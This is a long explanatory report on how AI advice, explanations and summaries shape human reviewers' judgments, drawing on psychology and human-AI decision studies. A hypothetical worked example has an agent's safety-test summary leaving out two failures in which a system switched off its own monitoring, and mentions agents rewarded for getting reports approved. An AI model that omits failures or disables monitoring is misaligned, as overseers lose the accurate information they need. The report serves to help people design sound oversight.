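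Precise instructions give a model less room to favor one conclusion, but they may not remove it entirely. In the medical experiments in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, the gap between GLM-5.2's conclusions under different framings fell from 88 percentage points to 72 and then to 54 as the request became more specific. A board that specified its question this carefully would still have reason to ask for the alternative analyses.

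### When many teams use one model

The coin tosses gave each participant's agent its own set of leanings. In ordinary use, the leanings come from the model, so different teams may get the same ones. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs.

Suppose experts are evenly split between two options and ten teams each choose one independently. All ten will choose the same option about once in 500 times. If they all use agents that lean toward the same option, and each team follows its agent 86% of the time, all ten will choose that option 22% of the time. A reader who didn't know about the shared lean would take the ten matching analyses as strong evidence that the choice was right. If the agents' leans had been random, the teams would have been divided, and the reader would have seen that the question was open.

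IT之家 reports that the researchers warn such a "false consensus" could weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. For example, if the analyst's employer and an outside tester both used the same model to plan their tests, they might both report the average failure rate and not look at the worst scenario.

It is unclear how far this has already happened in research. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 81% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots in their research as of February and March 2026, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Adopters posted more working papers than the others, so more than a fifth of new papers probably involved agents.

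The 91% also comes from one model on one task. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex and found more variety in their methods. When a prompt pushed them to confirm a hypothesis, Claude Code mainly changed which countries it included, while Codex changed the statistical estimator and the control variables. Using agents from two companies may therefore give an organisation some protection against a shared method.

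The same experiment found that the prompt barely changed the numerical estimates, but that Claude Code almost always described the evidence as supportive when told to. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, by contrast, reports that agents told only what to believe selected final analyses that fitted the belief. A reviewer who checks only the estimates or only the wording could therefore miss the prompt's influence.

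Many models may share some leans, in which case switching companies won't help. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports that 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Models that answer without reasoning step by step produced a narrow range of similar ideas, and reasoning models produced a wider range. But no model spontaneously proposed that something has no effect (a null hypothesis), which human scientists do more freely. For the cooperative, the null hypothesis would be that the advisory service doesn't work.

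An accompanying analysis of 39 million papers found that claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release. The timing is consistent with models shaping what scientists propose, but other changes in publishing could have contributed to the decline.

The scientists in that study favoured ideas that resembled their own, and senior social scientists were the harshest critics, so they don't seem to have adopted whatever the models suggested. The scientists knew the work well and had something to compare the proposals with. The analysts in the farm trial were new to the subject and usually heard the agent's view before stating their own.

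## Can reviewers tell how much they took from the model?

A manager who asks an analyst how much of a signed report came from the agent may not get a correct answer. In the farm trial, few participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, although coin tosses had decided most of those choices. They may have thought the agent was irrelevant, but experiments going back decades suggest that many people couldn't have answered correctly even if someone had asked them directly how much the agent had influenced them.

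### Why people get their own reasons wrong

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

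Nisbett and Wilson argue that people don't observe the process that produces their judgments. When people are asked why they chose something, they look for a plausible cause and report that. A stocking's knit or sheerness is a plausible reason for liking it, but its position on a table isn't.

Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people can tell what influenced their judgments. Participants read a job applicant's file and rated her. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee at her interview and whether the participant expected to meet her. They then compared each fact's actual effect on the ratings with the effect participants reported. The correlation between the two was 0.94 for ratings of her intelligence, where 1 is a perfect match, but −0.31 for ratings of how much participants liked her.

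Other people who never saw the file guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments. Their guesses closely resembled the readers' reports, and were about as accurate for intelligence and as inaccurate for liking. The readers seemed to be relying on general beliefs about what influences people, which are sometimes right.

These correlations are between group averages, so some individual readers could still have known what had swayed them. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that readers did have some access to their own reasoning. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies don't show that people can never be accurate.

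Their standard for self-knowledge is still useful. A person's report of their own reasoning demonstrates self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows the general situation. Any colleague could guess that the analyst will credit the test results and the server logs for her verdict. If she says the same, the manager has learned little about how she reached that verdict.

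### Estate agents who denied following the price

*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Northcraft and Neale (1987) asked students and estate agents to tour a house and value it, and varied the listing price they saw. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listing price affected their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted that it had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

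The agents may have been sincere. An agent who starts from a high price can look for features that justify it, and most houses have some. She really did consider those features, so she mentions them when she explains her valuation. Experience gives her more good reasons to cite, which would make the price's influence harder for her to see.

People are also bad at reporting the influence of anchoring, because it seems an absurd reason for a judgment. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, 60 students estimated how people had behaved on average in several studies, and some first learned what one participant had done. This anchor had a huge effect on some estimates and none on others. The students said each time that they had relied on it moderately, so their answers did not show when it had mattered.

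Professionals don't always anchor to the same degree. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents, so listing prices $30,000 apart would produce valuations about $20,000 apart. But in *An Investigation into the Impact of Previous Expert Value Estimates* (Diaz, 1997), appraisers were given an anonymous expert's earlier valuation, and its effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

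An analyst who says the agent's 0.3% didn't influence her could therefore be right, but her saying so is poor evidence, because the estate agents said the same about the listing price.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at once, and no more than 26% when every later sign of detection was counted.

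Independent raters found the explanations for swapped photographs as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some people cited a feature, such as dark hair, that only the rejected woman had. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, other researchers have found it in consumer and moral decisions too.

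The experiment doesn't establish how people produce their explanations. Nisbett and Wilson's account would suggest that they build a plausible one from the photograph in front of them, without consulting a memory of choosing it.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but don't mention it. In their computer version, 41 participants chose between colour photographs and saw their supposed choice for five seconds before explaining it. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants correctly identified 84% of the swapped pairs, with few false alarms. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, had also widened at swaps they didn't mention.

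Ten participants never objected to a swap. Nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen anyway.

These swaps were probably easier to notice than the card trick in the original experiment, so the result doesn't show that people noticed in that experiment too. It weakens the claim that people are blind to their own choices, but it doesn't make written justifications look any more reliable, because people will apparently explain a choice they know isn't theirs if they think the situation calls for it. An analyst whose employer requires a paragraph of reasons is in such a situation, and she could write a convincing one for a verdict she knows she took from the agent.

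### Remembering where an idea came from

Psychologists call the process of working out where a memory came from source monitoring. On the standard account, people have to infer the source from features of the memory, such as sights and sounds, the setting, and traces of the thinking that went into it. If these features aren't enough to identify the source, people use cues such as how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind.

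Working with a chatbot blurs these cues. If the chatbot suggests an idea and a person then spends ten minutes developing it, her memory of the idea includes her own effort.

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people propose five solutions to each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each idea was one to three keywords, which the participant then turned into a sentence. Participants used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw their sentences again and said whether they had used AI to come up with the idea and whether they had used it to write the sentence.

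| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

People who had put an AI's idea into their own words did worse at identifying its source than the 50% expected from guessing, and usually thought the idea was theirs. They were about 80% confident on average, and no more confident when right than when wrong. A statistical model of the answers suggests that people remembered the source of only about 39% of the ideas they recognised and guessed the rest.

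The 40 ideas were short, and the participants had no reason to care about them or expect a memory test. An analyst who spends two days on one exclusion rule would probably remember better who proposed it. Still, the second row of the table resembles what happens when a reviewer writes up an agent's argument herself. Employers may ask for justifications in the reviewer's own words to make sure she has thought about the matter, but that could also make her more likely to remember the argument as her own.

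### Suggestions that changed writers' views

A model can also influence a person's opinion while she is writing. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in Science Advances in March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about contested issues, such as the death penalty, while an AI suggested completions that favoured one side. A survey afterwards showed that their own attitudes had moved towards the AI's side, and most participants hadn't noticed the bias.

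Warnings before the task and explanations after it didn't prevent the shift. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves, since expressing a view can change what a person believes.

Writers who are warned that the suggestions may be biased still don't know how far their own opinions have moved. To work that out, they would need to remember what they thought before. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman in which high school students discussed busing pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration. A student working for the researchers argued against whatever the rest of the group believed and changed many minds. The others then tried to recall the opinions they had given a week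 or two earlier. They knew the researchers would check their answers, but their memories had shifted towards their new views, and none of them said the discussion had changed their position.

An analyst who started out suspicious of the 40 discarded trials could, after a long exchange with the agent, remember having always thought they were ordinary crashes. She would then honestly tell her manager that the agent didn't change her mind.

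### Does knowing about AI help?

Understanding language models may not help people judge their own use of them. Requarth describes a study, *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately.

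This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worse at judging their performance. The people who know most about these tools may differ in other ways, such as being more enthusiastic about them. Judging how many answers are right is also a different task from judging how much of an answer came from the model, though an analyst who overrates her performance is unlikely to suspect that she relied on the model too much.

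Evidence that teaching helps is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites an experiment, co-authored by Aru, in which a short lesson did not make people less likely to follow ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

### The disappearance of "I don't know"

A reviewer's most useful report may be that she can't tell whether the analysis is right. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how AI advice affects such admissions. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always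 got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen automatically, as it does for a reviewer who receives a finished draft. With no money at stake, people declined 35% of the questions without the advice and 1% with it.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the conditions without money at stake, people were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 among people without AI, close to their 28% accuracy, and 75.9 among people with AI, who were right 10% of the time.

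The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and left the total unchanged for "I don't know". Answering therefore makes sense only if a person thinks she is more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants without AI got 33% right and declined to answer 21%, which works out to an average loss of 1.3 cents per question. Paid participants with AI got 17% right, declined only 2% and lost an average of 6.4 cents. Their confidence was 73.5, almost double the 37.7 of those without it.

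Paying people made them consult the AI less often. In a later experiment with a reminder before every question, payment raised the share of questions participants declined from 2% to 8%. Paid participants without AI in that experiment declined 41%.

As in the puzzle experiments, people had some reason to trust the AI, because nobody had told them it was unreliable on these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that they haven't tested advice that is usually right. With a good model, people could be justified in both answering more often and feeling more confident.

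For a manager, though, a reviewer's confidence would still mean something different when AI is involved. People's confidence roughly matched what they knew when they worked without AI, but when they used it, their confidence seems to have reflected how convincing they found the answer on the screen. If an analyst tells her manager she is 75% sure that the 40 trials were server failures, that figure may reflect only how confident the agent's answer sounded.

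### What people report accurately

People are much better at reporting what happened than at reporting what influenced them. Most analysts in the farm trial correctly recalled their choices. Grassi and colleagues' participants estimated how often they had spoken up about a swap and were off by only about a quarter of a swap on average. In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, people remembered about 80% of the time who had written a sentence, even in the mixed cases, because wording and style gave them clues that a three-word idea didn't.

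Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report accurately what influenced them when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. They cite clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, whose accounts of how they weigh evidence at least partly match their judgments, probably because their training includes explicit rules for weighing it.

By this standard, an agent's influence should be easier to report than the influence of a pair of stockings' position. An analyst knows that she read the agent's argument, and an argument is an obvious reason to change one's mind. If she opened the report with no idea why the trials had failed and the agent's explanation convinced her, she can probably say so.

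But an analyst's conclusion has many other plausible causes, including the data, her training and the arguments themselves once she has accepted them. The agent's influence is harder to notice when it comes from a choice of wording, an early number or an option it never mentioned. Professional norms may also bias her report of what influenced her, because a careful analyst is supposed to rely on evidence and she may assume she did.

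### What to ask the analyst

An interview is therefore most useful when the manager asks about events, such as which logs the analyst opened, who first proposed excluding the 40 trials, whether she asked the agent for alternatives and whether she ever disagreed with it. Her answer about who proposed the exclusion is the least reliable of these, but the manager can usually check it against the saved conversation with the agent. The manager should ask soon after the review, before the analyst forgets what the agent contributed.

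An analyst's admission that an idea came from the model is better evidence than a claim that the idea was their own. Zindulka and colleagues found that when people had written the sentence themselves, they claimed 92% of their own ideas as their own, but also 62% of the AI's. They credited the AI with 38% of its ideas and 8% of their own. If half of the ideas came from each source, "that was my idea" would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 83% for "that came from the AI". An analyst would have more reason than these volunteers to claim an idea, so the claim would be even less reliable and the admission more reliable.

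A written justification can show that the analyst can state reasons for the verdict, and if she can also answer a new objection, that she understands them. But even a long, confident justification can't show that those reasons led her to the verdict. In experiments where the photograph a person had chosen was secretly swapped for another, people who missed the swap explained their "choice" as confidently as they explained real ones.

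The form she signs could also ask what she couldn't check. If she writes that she opened only 5 of the 40 logs and can't rule out tampering in the rest, the manager knows what to investigate before the release. A blank answer is harder to interpret, because people with an AI's answer in front of them rarely say they don't know.

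## Do a model's explanations help reviewers judge, or only persuade them?

The release report gives the analyst reasons for discarding 40 trials. If one reason is that trial 312 ended in a server crash recorded at line 88 of its log, she can open the log and check. A claim that the discarded trials are typical of an overloaded server gives her something to repeat to her manager but nothing to look up. Either explanation would probably make her more willing to sign, but only the reference to the log makes it easier for her to find out if the agent is wrong.

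A sentence she can't check may still convince her because it fits what she already knows. *Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) studied how one person can shape another's reading of objective information by offering a story that makes sense of it. The stories shifted people's beliefs, and a good fit with the facts was a key part of their appeal. The people telling the stories expected this and tailored them to the facts. A language model also has the facts available when it writes its rationale, so the rationale will usually fit them even when the conclusion is wrong.

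### Explanations that make checking cheap

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Checking the answer with the explanation has to take less effort than working it out again.

A step in a proof can help a reviewer check an answer. Suppose an agent says that 8,633 is not a prime number. Someone testing this by hand would divide by each prime in turn and find no factor until the 24th, which is 89. If the agent adds that 8,633 is 89 times 97, the reviewer can confirm the answer with one multiplication, whether or not the agent found it that way. Fok and Weld accept that a faithful account of a model's reasoning is useful for debugging the model or predicting how it will do on other cases, but they consider it much less important for a single decision.

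A cited passage can also help a reader verify a model's answer. In one example, a model says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted source. In another, a model wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it. The review praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who sees only the highlights can confirm Einstein's birthplace but not the reviewer's verdict. A fluent rationale has the same weakness if it gives a credible reason for a wrong answer.

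A little algebra shows how cheap the check has to be. Say that solving a problem takes time *s*, checking the model's answer takes time *v*, and the model is right in a share *p* of cases. A reviewer who checks first, and solves the problem herself only when the check fails, needs on average

*v* + (1 − *p*)*s*

Reliably checking a model's answer, and doing a fresh analysis only when the answer is wrong, saves time on average if *v* < *ps*, where *v* is the time the check takes, *p* is the probability that the model is right, and *s* is the time a fresh analysis takes. If the model is right 90% of the time, the check saves time when it takes less than 90% as long as a fresh analysis.

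Even a poor model can help if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy and a model with only 10% accuracy. If she can always tell when the model is right, she can accept those answers and classify the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. This saves her time only if each check takes less than a tenth of the time she needs to classify an image, since she still has to classify 90% of the images herself.

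Fok and Weld also list 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. On the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. They found no such gain on 21 of the other 24. On the remaining three, people did gain, but they gained a similar amount when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published, so knowing the results may have influenced their classifications and made the pattern look neater than it is.

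Their argument also implies that there are some conclusions, such as "safe to release," that no explanation can help a reviewer verify. The analyst can check that a log shows a crash or that a percentage is correct, but no passage she could look up would establish that the release is safe.

### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Their tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering logic questions. Two of the three unclear cases on Fok and Weld's list come from this study.

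Such an effect can look like success. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and explanations raise both figures by 15 percentage points. On yes-or-no questions where the model is right 90% of the time, her accuracy rises from 78% to 90%. But her approval becomes weaker evidence that the model is right, since its likelihood ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.7.

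*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring the relevant information an explanation could add to a person's own judgment separately from the change in performance when people actually see the explanation. An explanation could contain something an analyst didn't know and still make her decisions worse if it also stops her from looking further.

### Screening proposals with and without a rationale

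*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written rationales on a real screening task. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, had to decide which entries to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge should get further review. The researchers had 228 people screen 48 entries. Each screener was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: screening without AI, seeing a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass or reject each entry, or seeing that recommendation with a written rationale.

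According to Okoone, a technology company that summarised the 2026 version of the paper, screeners who saw the AI's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale. Those who screened without AI reached the same verdict as the AI in 54% of cases. The recommendation itself therefore raised agreement by about 21 points, and the rationale seems to have made little difference to the overall rate.

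The rationale mattered much more for mistaken rejections. In ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, co-author Charles Ayoubi reports that when the AI recommended rejecting entries that experts rated highly, screeners overrode it about 80% of the time without a rationale and 40% of the time with one. They therefore accepted 20% of the mistaken rejections without a rationale and 60% with one. This means their approval could be at most 5 times as likely for a correct rejection as for a mistaken one without a rationale, and at most 1.7 times as likely with one.

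A large change of this kind can barely change the overall agreement rate. If mistaken rejections made up 5% of all decisions, a rise of 40 percentage points in how often reviewers accepted them would raise total agreement by only 2 percentage points.

The earliest results suggest that a rationale persuades most on matters of judgment. Some of MIT Solve's criteria were factual, and others called for personal judgment. When the AI rejected an entry on factual grounds, adding a rationale made no significant difference to how often screeners followed the AI. On matters of judgment, they followed it 12 percentage points more often with a rationale. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because a screener can check a factual objection against the application but has no similar way to check a claim that an idea lacks promise.

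Similarly, records of mouse movements show that screeners who engaged more with the AI's factual objections overrode them more often, especially when they had a rationale to examine. They may have been looking for errors because they already had doubts, so these records don't show that engagement caused the overrides.

The effects were similar for experts and non-experts, but Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether a specialist in global health would resist a weak rationale.

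The rationales did not improve decisions in either version of the paper, but the versions differ on whether they removed the benefit of the AI's advice. In the conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both groups with AI did better than the group without it, and adding a rationale brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the later version as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales.

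"Better" here means closer to the verdicts of a panel of four experts, who could have misjudged an early-stage idea. Ayoubi's figures also cover only good entries that the AI rejected, and there can't have been many of those among the 48 entries. The size of the drop from 80% to 40% is therefore less certain than its direction.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) recommends withholding AI rationales when people screen ideas. That makes sense when the reviewer can read a short application and judge it herself. It would work badly for the release report, because an analyst given only the verdict "safe" would have no argument to check and no reference to look up in the logs.

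It might be better to keep the references and drop the persuasive prose. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, proposes an experiment that would help settle this. It would compare four groups: people working alone, people given only a prediction, people given a prediction with a rationale linked to evidence, and people whose system can decline to decide or ask for more information. An employer could run the same comparison on old release reports with errors deliberately added.

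### The explanation doctors trusted most

An explanation's format may affect trust more than accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a conversational AI. For each of 40 cases, every doctor read the patient's file for up to 90 seconds, saw the AI's diagnosis and explanation, and chose between three diagnoses. The explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The researchers also varied how often the AI was wrong.

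| Explanation | Right diagnoses | Time per case | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 seconds | 4.05 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 seconds | 3.02 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 seconds | 4.17 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 seconds | 3.53 |

Doctors trusted highlighted text the most, and more of them preferred it than any other format, partly because they already knew it from other chatbots. The differences in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. Each format had only 6 to 10 mistakes in 220 diagnoses, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between formats. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether explaining the diagnosis helped.

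The doctors noticed when the AI was less reliable. Their trust fell from 4.66 to 2.72, and their time per case rose from 88 seconds to 102. With decision trees, the average rose from 79 seconds to 107, but with tables it rose only from 85 to 91. If the doctors spent the extra time checking, the format affected how much they checked, but the extra time could also reflect confusion.

In a study of skin lesions published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, primary care doctors and laypeople judged images with various kinds of help, including an AI prediction alone and an explanation written by a language model. Chu and colleagues did not include this comparison. DHInsights (2026) reports that adding explanations might do more harm than good in some situations.

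### When the summary leaves something out

What a model shows a reviewer can shape the verdict, even if the model gives no reason for it. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the exit closest to the start. If the model marks one exit and draws the path to it, a person can confirm that the path is open, but not that the other exits are further away. They expect that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve this problem, which is true if the paths drawn really are the shortest. If the model drew detours to two of the exits, the third would look closest, and a person could trace every path without finding a mistake.

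The analyst is in this position when she reads a summary instead of the full results. Suppose the agent ran 200 safety tests and the system failed ten. The summary lists eight as the main failures and describes each one accurately. The analyst assumes that the system passed the other 192.

Twenty of the tests gave the system a chance to switch off its own monitoring. It did so in three, but two of these are the failures that the summary leaves out. Before reading, the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is unsafe. She expects an unsafe system to switch off its monitoring in 15% of such tests, and a safe one to do so by accident in 2%. If the tests are independent, seeing *k* failures in 20 multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

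(0.15/0.02)^*k* × (0.85/0.98)^(20 − *k*)

| | Full results | Agent's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tests reported | 10 | 8 |
| Monitoring switched off | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Odds of "unsafe" multiplied by | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the system is unsafe | 81% | 5% |

The summary makes the reviewer slightly more confident than she was before, although the full results should alarm her. She reasons correctly from the summary. She also hasn't deferred to the agent's verdict or been persuaded by its argument, because the summary doesn't have to contain either.

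The overall failure rate would hardly have warned her, since it is 5% with all ten failures and 4% with eight. Which two are missing matters more than the rate. An agent that ranked failures by how common they were could drop these two without intending to mislead, since most of the others might belong to larger groups. Ranking alone can have a similar effect if the list includes all ten failures but the analyst has time to investigate only the first five.

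An explainer's intentions matter more when the explainer gains from the reader's mistake. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023) recounts a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cooperative explainers from adversarial ones. Cooperative explainers want the user to have the most accurate explanation, whereas a company that has to justify refusing a loan is an adversarial explainer. An agent rewarded for getting its reports approved could have a similar conflict of interest.

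Most of the usual signs of influence would be missing. The flip rate would not measure the effect of a summary that both versions of an agent used, and an analyst asked what convinced her would truthfully name the test results. Arguments for both sides wouldn't help if they drew on the same eight failures. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) also found that giving people evidence for and against, without a recommendation, did not significantly improve their decisions.

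Spot checks work much better when the analyst knows where to look. If she opens 20 of the 192 supposedly passed tests at random, she has about a 20% chance of finding one of the two missing failures. She would have to open 57 for an even chance. If she instead suspects a problem with monitoring and opens 10 of the 19 monitoring tests that seem to have passed, her chance is 79%.

It would take less work to let her verify that the summary is complete. Her employer could require the agent to state the total number of failures and list the identifier of every failed test. The analyst could then search the results file for tests marked as failed, find ten, and see that the summary describes only eight. This check takes a minute, but it relies on the labels in the file being correct. If the agent also assigned those labels and marked the two omitted tests as passed, she would have to read the transcripts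 to find out.

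## Does forming a view first keep a judgment independent?

The most commonly proposed remedy is for the reviewer to record her own view before she sees the model's. She then forms her view without an earlier figure to anchor on, and she has something to compare the model's answer with. For example, an analyst who has gone through the test results herself can notice when the agent's summary leaves out two failures.

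If a reviewer records her view before seeing the model's verdict, the verdict can't have influenced that view. But she usually signs after seeing the verdict, and experiments differ on how well forming a view first keeps the judgment she signs independent of the model's.

### From the evidence to the suspect

Forensic science has the most developed version of this remedy. A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print. Crime-scene marks are often smudged, and an examiner who has already studied the suspect's print may see its features in the smudge. The FBI matched a mark from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with the attack. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, recounts that an official inquiry pointed to circular reasoning, and that the FBI's laboratory responded by putting more emphasis on working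 in one direction, from the evidence to the suspect.

In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed that DNA analysts interpret the crime scene sample and record the result before seeing the suspect's profile. A case manager decides what to test and withholds details that the analyst doesn't need for the test. The analyst can revise the first interpretation later, as long as she documents the change.

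*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) calls this too permissive, because a documented change can still come from bias. In its version, linear sequential unmasking, the examiner also records how confident she is in her first analysis. She can revise a tentative judgment fairly easily, but if she wants to change one she was sure of, the rules might require another examiner to review it blind, or might forbid the change. The letter argues for these rules but doesn't test them.

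According to Dror, an Oregon court in 2024 barred prosecutors from saying that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner knew those conclusions before starting.

In the release report, the logs of the 40 discarded trials are like the crime-scene mark, and the agent's explanation is like the suspect's print. An analyst who first reads the agent's explanation that the server was overloaded may then see signs of overload in logs she would otherwise have questioned.

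### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast screening provides evidence on a much larger scale, because many programmes have two people read every mammogram. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screenings in which neither reader saw the other's verdict. The first reader recalled 2,928 women for further tests, which found 616 cancers. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. A smaller share of the extra recalls found cancer (13% against 21%), but a second reader who copied the first would have found none of those 82 cancers.

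Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues studied how seeing the first reader's verdict affects the second reader in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021). The data covered 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres, some of which hid the verdict. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if the verdict was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the verdict made almost no difference.

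Disagreements matter because they trigger arbitration, in which a third reader or a group decides. If seeing the verdict caused the whole difference, about 2,200 of the 39,407 recalls where the verdict was visible would otherwise have gone to arbitration. After arbitration, 22.1% of recalled women had cancer where the verdict was hidden and 20.6% where it was visible. The share of all women with a detected cancer was about the same in both groups.

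The centres chose their own practice, so other differences between them may explain part of this. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded. The influence was modest in any case, perhaps because these readers examine every image themselves and read at least 5,000 cases a year. An analyst who signs a few release reports a year has less experience.

### Answering before the AI does

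The corresponding remedy for AI advice is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgments.

The best-known experiment with AI is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI named the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. These are the results for finding the ingredient:

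| | Right when the AI was wrong | Copied the AI's wrong answer | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

Forcing prevented roughly half of the harm from wrong advice but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so people must also have followed right advice less often. The figures imply that they accepted about 72% of right answers without forcing and 67% with it. If accepting an answer counts as signing it, forcing raises the likelihood ratio of a signature from 1.1 to 1.4, which is still only weak evidence that the answer is right.

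Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of forcing, so their experiment doesn't show that answering first is what helps. A delay may work as well as a written answer.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) tested the effect of answering first, on its own, among trainee teachers judging classroom scenarios. Those who responded before seeing the AI's recommendation were less susceptible to misleading advice. The paper also describes a risk that people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice.

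In an experiment reported in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of animals for 33 possible findings, and an AI flagged the findings it rated as likely. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first. After seeing the flags, the second group changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of the judgments that had differed from the AI's.

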